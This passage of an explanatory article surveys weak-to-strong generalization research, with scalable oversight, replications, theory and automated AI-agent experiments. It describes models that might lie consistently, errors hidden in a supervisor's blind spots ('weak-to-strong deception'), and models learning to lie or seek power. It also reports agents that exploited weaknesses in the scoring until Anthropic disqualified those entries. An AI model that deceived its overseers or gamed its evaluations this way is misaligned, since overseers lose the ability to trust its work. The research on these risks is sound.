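Leike did not want to rely on the leap of faith either. He proposed combining weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight, which improves the supervision itself. For example, people could compare answers with the help of an AI assistant that points out flaws, and developers could use weak-to-strong methods to train a reward model on those comparisons. Developers could also train a model with scalable oversight alone and use a separate weak-to-strong reward model to check its behaviour. Radhakrishnan likewise thought researchers should mix the two approaches freely and compare any new method with both.

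Weak-to-strong training could be one of several checks for whether a model is lying. Leike suggested comparing a model's claims with its answers to rephrased questions, with what researchers find inside it, and with the claims of copies given weak-to-strong training on human labels. A model that passed enough of these checks would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar". He hoped to add checks until lying consistently took more ability than the best models had. But the copies and the original might share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their disagreement.

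Leike also estimated how far the combination might reach. The target was a model up to four orders of magnitude beyond human level in effective pretraining compute. Naive weak-to-strong training might cover one of these orders of magnitude, and people's ability to judge work they couldn't produce might cover one or two more, which would leave one or two for scalable oversight and other techniques. He called the target a rough educated guess, and added that a model able to outperform alignment researchers at every relevant task might be further beyond human level than that. He put superintelligence more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level.

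The proposal makes weak-to-strong generalization more useful because the method no longer has to solve the whole problem alone. Better labels would contain fewer of the systematic errors that students copied in the artificial tests. People would still have to trust the model on whatever they could not judge even with AI assistance.

### Aschenbrenner's endorsement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the paper's co-authors, was more hopeful about generalization than Leike. When he announced the paper in December 2023, he wrote that superhuman systems should intuitively "know" whether they are acting safely, and asked whether people could "summon" such concepts with only weak supervision. He also wrote that a GPT-2-level model could elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities". The results on language tasks support this claim when the students used the confidence loss, but the reward-modelling results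 do not.

He returned to the subject in June 2024 in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays on the future of AI. By then he had left OpenAI, and the company had disbanded the Superalignment team.

In the chapter, he asks how a model trained on easy problems that people can supervise will behave on hard ones that they can't. He suggests that training a model to be honest in simple cases might make it honest in general. He is "fairly optimistic" that simple methods can nudge generalization in the right direction and that researchers can learn to predict when it will fail. He expects scalable oversight to help people review a million lines of code. He is less confident that it will help when a model uses ideas its supervisors lack, as if it had invented quantum physics and they knew only Newtonian physics, and he hopes generalization will help more in those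 cases.

Aschenbrenner supports this by observing that RLHF using only English examples tends to produce good behaviour in French and Spanish too. His intuition is also that a superhuman model breaking the law should already know it is doing so, because lawbreaking is probably a natural concept for it. Finally, he cites the 2023 paper, writing that generalization crosses "some (but certainly not all)" of the gap between supervisor and student. He admits that he may be biased because he helped introduce the approach.

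The French and Spanish example is real generalization, but the model had read those languages in pretraining, and many people can check its work in them. A separate experiment in the 2023 paper is a closer test of his idea. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, then tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models improved on average, often on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, rated above 2000, they did no better than without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models often did well after training only on easy examples, although including harder ones generally raised accuracy. These results justify further research, but they don't support the greater hope he places in generalization for ideas beyond human understanding, because none of the experiments involved such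 ideas.

Aschenbrenner gives the overall plan, of which generalization is one part, "a pretty reasonable shot" at mostly working for somewhat superhuman systems. He compares supervising them to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a PhD. For vastly superhuman systems, though, he thinks people have no chance of solving the problem directly and will need millions of automated researchers. He concedes that evidence from current models may not extend to such systems, and that long training by trial and error could teach models to lie or seek power because those strategies work.

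Aschenbrenner also thinks the move from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman systems could take less than a year. That conflicts with the 2023 plan's assumption of a gradual takeoff. If he is right, people may have only a few months to find out whether they can trust the research of somewhat superhuman models.

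## Later theory, replications and automated experiments, 2024 to 2026

### Replication with open models

EleutherAI reproduced the main result without OpenAI's private models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, both of which anyone can download. The experiments covered 25 datasets, most of them from the 2023 paper. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25. On the other four, every model scored almost perfectly, which left no gap to recover.

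EleutherAI's attempts to increase the student's advantage over its weak supervisor mostly failed. It had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this produced no consistent gain. Two further changes to the loss didn't convincingly help. EleutherAI also trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activations and used them to make predictions, to replace the weak labels, or to discard the 10% of examples where classifier and label disagreed most. All three uses did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training.

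EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. If so, the rest of the gap comes from what a model can learn only from correct labels, and better methods of using weak labels would not close it.

EleutherAI tested its students on the same kinds of questions they had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that naive training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors when the test data differ from the training data. They got much better results on unfamiliar data by using several supervisors and adjusting the weight given to each during training. Unfamiliar cases matter for oversight because people would presumably want a superhuman model's judgement most on work unlike anything they had labelled.

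### When disagreement helps the student

Theorists have tried to explain how a student trained only to match its supervisor can end up more accurate. The best-known result comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It applies to tasks where the model predicts a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water. Error here means the average squared difference between the predictions and the truth, and disagreement means the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under certain assumptions,

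student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student's disagreement with the supervisor is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a disagreement of zero, so its error stays at 0.20.

The theorem assumes that the set of possible students is convex, meaning that averaging the predictions of any two gives the predictions of another possible student. This assumption holds when finetuning adjusts only a model's last linear layer. The theorem also assumes that one of the possible students is exactly right, and that training finds the student whose predictions are closest to the supervisor's.

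The proof treats the supervisor, the student and the truth as three points, with error as squared distance. Training picks the point in the student's set nearest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in that set. Because the set is convex, the lines from the student to the other two points meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to truth, which rearranges to give the bound.

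Disagreement therefore helps only when the student couldn't avoid it. A student that departed from its supervisor's labels at random would not improve. The bound also implies that a more flexible student has a smaller guaranteed gain, because it can reproduce more of the supervisor's errors. This is a mathematical version of the worry about imitation saliency.

In experiments on synthetic data, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain almost exactly equalled its disagreement with the supervisor. The match was looser on real data. When they trained a strong model on one set of molecules under eight different supervisors, the best supervisor's error minus the disagreement was 0.90, but the student's actual error was 1.07. A second version of the theorem allows for such discrepancies by adding error terms for limited data and for students that can only approximate the truth. The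 supervisor with the lowest predicted error still produced the best student, so the calculation helped in choosing between supervisors, although it requires knowing each supervisor's error.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the original theorem, which doesn't cover yes-or-no questions, to classification with cross-entropy. They also relaxed the convexity assumption by averaging several student models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

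### When the student inherits mistakes

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, by Seamus Somerstep and co-authors, is less hopeful about naive finetuning. It models a strong language model as a mixture of ways to respond, such as different personas. The weak teacher demonstrates the right way but makes systematic errors, and the paper proves that a student trained on the teacher's answers can't get rid of them. Without a pull towards its original behaviour, the student inherits the teacher's squared error in full. Adding that pull lowers this error but introduces error from the original model, which doesn't yet respond in the desired way. When the pull and the labels have equal weight, at least a quarter of the teacher's squared error and a quarter of the original model's remain.

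In one example, the teacher, Falcon 7B, answered in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on answers like this, then asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct". The finetuned model talked like a pirate and gave no rhymes, though the original GPT-3.5 answered correctly.

They instead put several of the teacher's answers into the strong model's prompt as examples, have the strong model write new answers, and train it on those. GPT-3.5 then named Paul Newman, still in the pirate style.

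This is consistent with the disagreement bound. In Somerstep's model, the student is flexible enough to represent the teacher's mistakes exactly, so unless something keeps it close to its original behaviour, its disagreement with the teacher falls to zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any gain. Rewriting the answers helps because it limits the training data to answers the strong model would itself produce, which leaves out many of the teacher's errors. Both results suggest that the harder it is for a student to reproduce its teacher's errors, the more it gains from naive finetuning.

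### What pretraining contributes

In May 2026, two groups published work on how the student's existing knowledge makes the gain possible. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested copies of two open models saved at successive points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were much smaller models, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, and the task was to predict which of two replies people had judged more helpful or more harmless.

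The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones overtook it, improved for a while and then levelled off. Students also did better when a linear classifier could detect the relevant concept in their activations before weak training began. For Pythia on harmlessness, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in results.

These results support the idea that weak labels elicit something the student has already learned. They don't resolve the problem of pretraining leakage, because both models learned from human-written text.

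The accompanying proof uses a much simpler model in which principal component analysis, a method for finding the main direction of variation in a dataset, stands in for pretraining. If this direction is close enough to the right answer, a student that starts from it improves until the supervisor's systematic errors stop it. A student that starts from a random point learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. The proof assumes idealised Gaussian data with one dominant direction that is relevant to the task.

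*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses training step by step in a two-layer network. It assumes that pretraining has narrowed the search to a small region that contains the right feature, without identifying the feature. Awano and Suzuki prove that the outputs of a specialised weak model are then enough for the student to find the feature, and that the amount of data required depends on the size of the region rather than on the much larger space of all inputs. The student also keeps the features it uses for other tasks. Under the same assumptions, ordinary finetuning on correct labels can overwrite those features when they resemble the new one.

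In the proof, the student surpasses the supervisor by learning its task while keeping other abilities that the supervisor never had. The proof does not guarantee that the student performs that task better than the supervisor. It also requires nearly all the training inputs to come from the right region, and it doesn't cover the training of the network's second layer. Awano and Suzuki tested their predictions only on synthetic data.

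### Errors the supervisor can't see

A student can beat its supervisor on average and still fail in exactly the cases where the supervisor wouldn't notice. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Wenkai Yang and co-authors looked for this pattern, which they call weak-to-strong deception.

They trained one copy of the strong model on weak labels for harmlessness alone, and another on the same labels plus a conflicting goal. They then collected the test items that only the first copy got right. The deception score is the share of these items that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't. A model counts as knowing an item if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75.

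The researchers created the conflict in two ways. In one, training rewarded the student whenever it made harmful predictions. In the other, training included 4,000 extra examples that taught helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. In the reward-modelling experiments, which used models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. Scores rose as the capability gap between supervisor and student widened, and the pattern was the same when the student was given only the supervisor's preferred answer and not its confidence. Adding an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the scores somewhat, but training only on weak labels that were both correct and confident did not.

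"Deception" is too strong a word for what the score measures. The researchers treat any positive score as evidence of deception, but randomly scattered errors would also produce one, because some would fall on items that only the strong model knows. With GPT-2-XL as supervisor, they found that the score grew faster than the share of such items, and concluded that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive. A simpler explanation is that the second goal has more influence where the supervisor is unsure or often wrong, because its labels there only weakly counteract that goal. The student need not intend to hide anything or know what its supervisor can see. The practical problem is the same, since people would miss these errors whatever caused them.

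Later work has not directly confirmed the result. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a strong model's errors it makes confidently on items where the weak model is uncertain. They compared four combinations of training methods on two human-preference datasets. Of the statistics they examined, the variance of the strong model's predictions was most strongly associated with these confident errors, and they suggest using it as an early warning. Their measure doesn't compare students trained with and without a conflicting goal, so it can't show whether such a goal pushes errors into the supervisor's blind spots.

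### An automated search for better methods

By 2026, AI agents could run weak-to-strong experiments themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. The baseline was a PGR of 0.23, which two of the researchers had reached in seven days of tuning earlier methods, including plain training on weak labels and training only on the confident ones. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

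Each agent worked in its own computing environment, where it could run experiments, and shared findings and code with the others. The researchers had removed all the correct labels, but an agent could submit predictions to a separate server as often as it liked, and the server returned a PGR. Each agent received a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

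The comparison with the two researchers is uneven because they were tuning existing methods, while the agents started with working code for those methods and were free to invent others. Still, the increase from 0.23 to 0.97 is very large, and it counts against extending EleutherAI's suggestion to this task because ordinary training had clearly not brought out everything the student could do.

One of the methods the agents found, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels before the student learns from them:

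1. Ask the untrained student which of the two replies is better, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. Its average preference is a first estimate of the right answer.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each item, using clues such as its confidence and whether the student agrees with it. This step uses no correct labels.
3. Combine the two into a new label with Bayes' rule, which weighs the student's first estimate against the reliability of the supervisor's choice.
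4. Train the student on the new labels, then use its improved predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and correct the labels again. Do this twice.

Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right on 60% of such items, the updated probability for A is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, so A is still more likely to be better. If the supervisor is right on 90% of them, the probability for A falls to about 21%. The confidence loss also combines the student's prediction with the supervisor's label, but it gives the student's prediction the same weight on every item.

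Another method the agents discovered, with a PGR of 0.75, trains the student on only half of the examples, chosen mainly because their weak labels fit how the student already groups similar examples. EleutherAI tried a similar kind of filtering, and it didn't help. The agents' version is more elaborate and discards far more data, and they developed it on a single task with constant feedback on their scores. It is hard to tell which of these differences mattered.

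### How well the discoveries transferred

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on new data, where the model had to judge whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before training, and those were much weaker for code.

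The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own production systems. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it was the method with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the best one would have done. Sonnet 4's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The team had asked for these preferences in only one simple way and suspects that a better approach would have produced a stronger signal.

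The agents also exploited weaknesses in the scoring and patterns in the datasets in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Even legitimate methods benefited from repeated scoring on the same test items, so the best method would probably score somewhat below 0.97 on new ones. The results on mathematics suggest that repeated scoring can't explain most of the gain.

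### Why a score of 0.97 leaves the original problem open

The methods train the student without correct labels, but the agents found them using scores computed from correct labels. Each time an agent submitted predictions, the server returned the fraction of the gap it had closed, and the agents kept the ideas that scored well. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such score, so they wouldn't know which of their ideas closed 0.97 of the gap.

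Researchers could instead search for a method on tasks with known answers, much as Radhakrishnan suggested for testing oversight methods, and then apply the best one to tasks without them. The transfer tests are therefore more relevant to human oversight than the headline figure. Both of the agents' ideas looked good on chat and mathematics, but one made results worse on code, which the researchers could tell only because they had correct labels.

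Anthropic hopes that a method general enough to work across subjects could help train automated researchers to judge research that has no clear score. But in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that automating such research could lead to convincing but badly mistaken assessments of whether a system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, because many of the tasks involved are hard to supervise.

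*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the same approach to ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy. The methods the agents found also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen during the search, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those they had used. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided.

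In one of the tests, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for ways to improve a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that within 60 hours Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 designed the training and used benchmark scores to see which designs worked, whereas the weak supervisors in the 2023 experiments supplied their own judgements as labels. The experiment covered only failures that people already knew how to measure, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.
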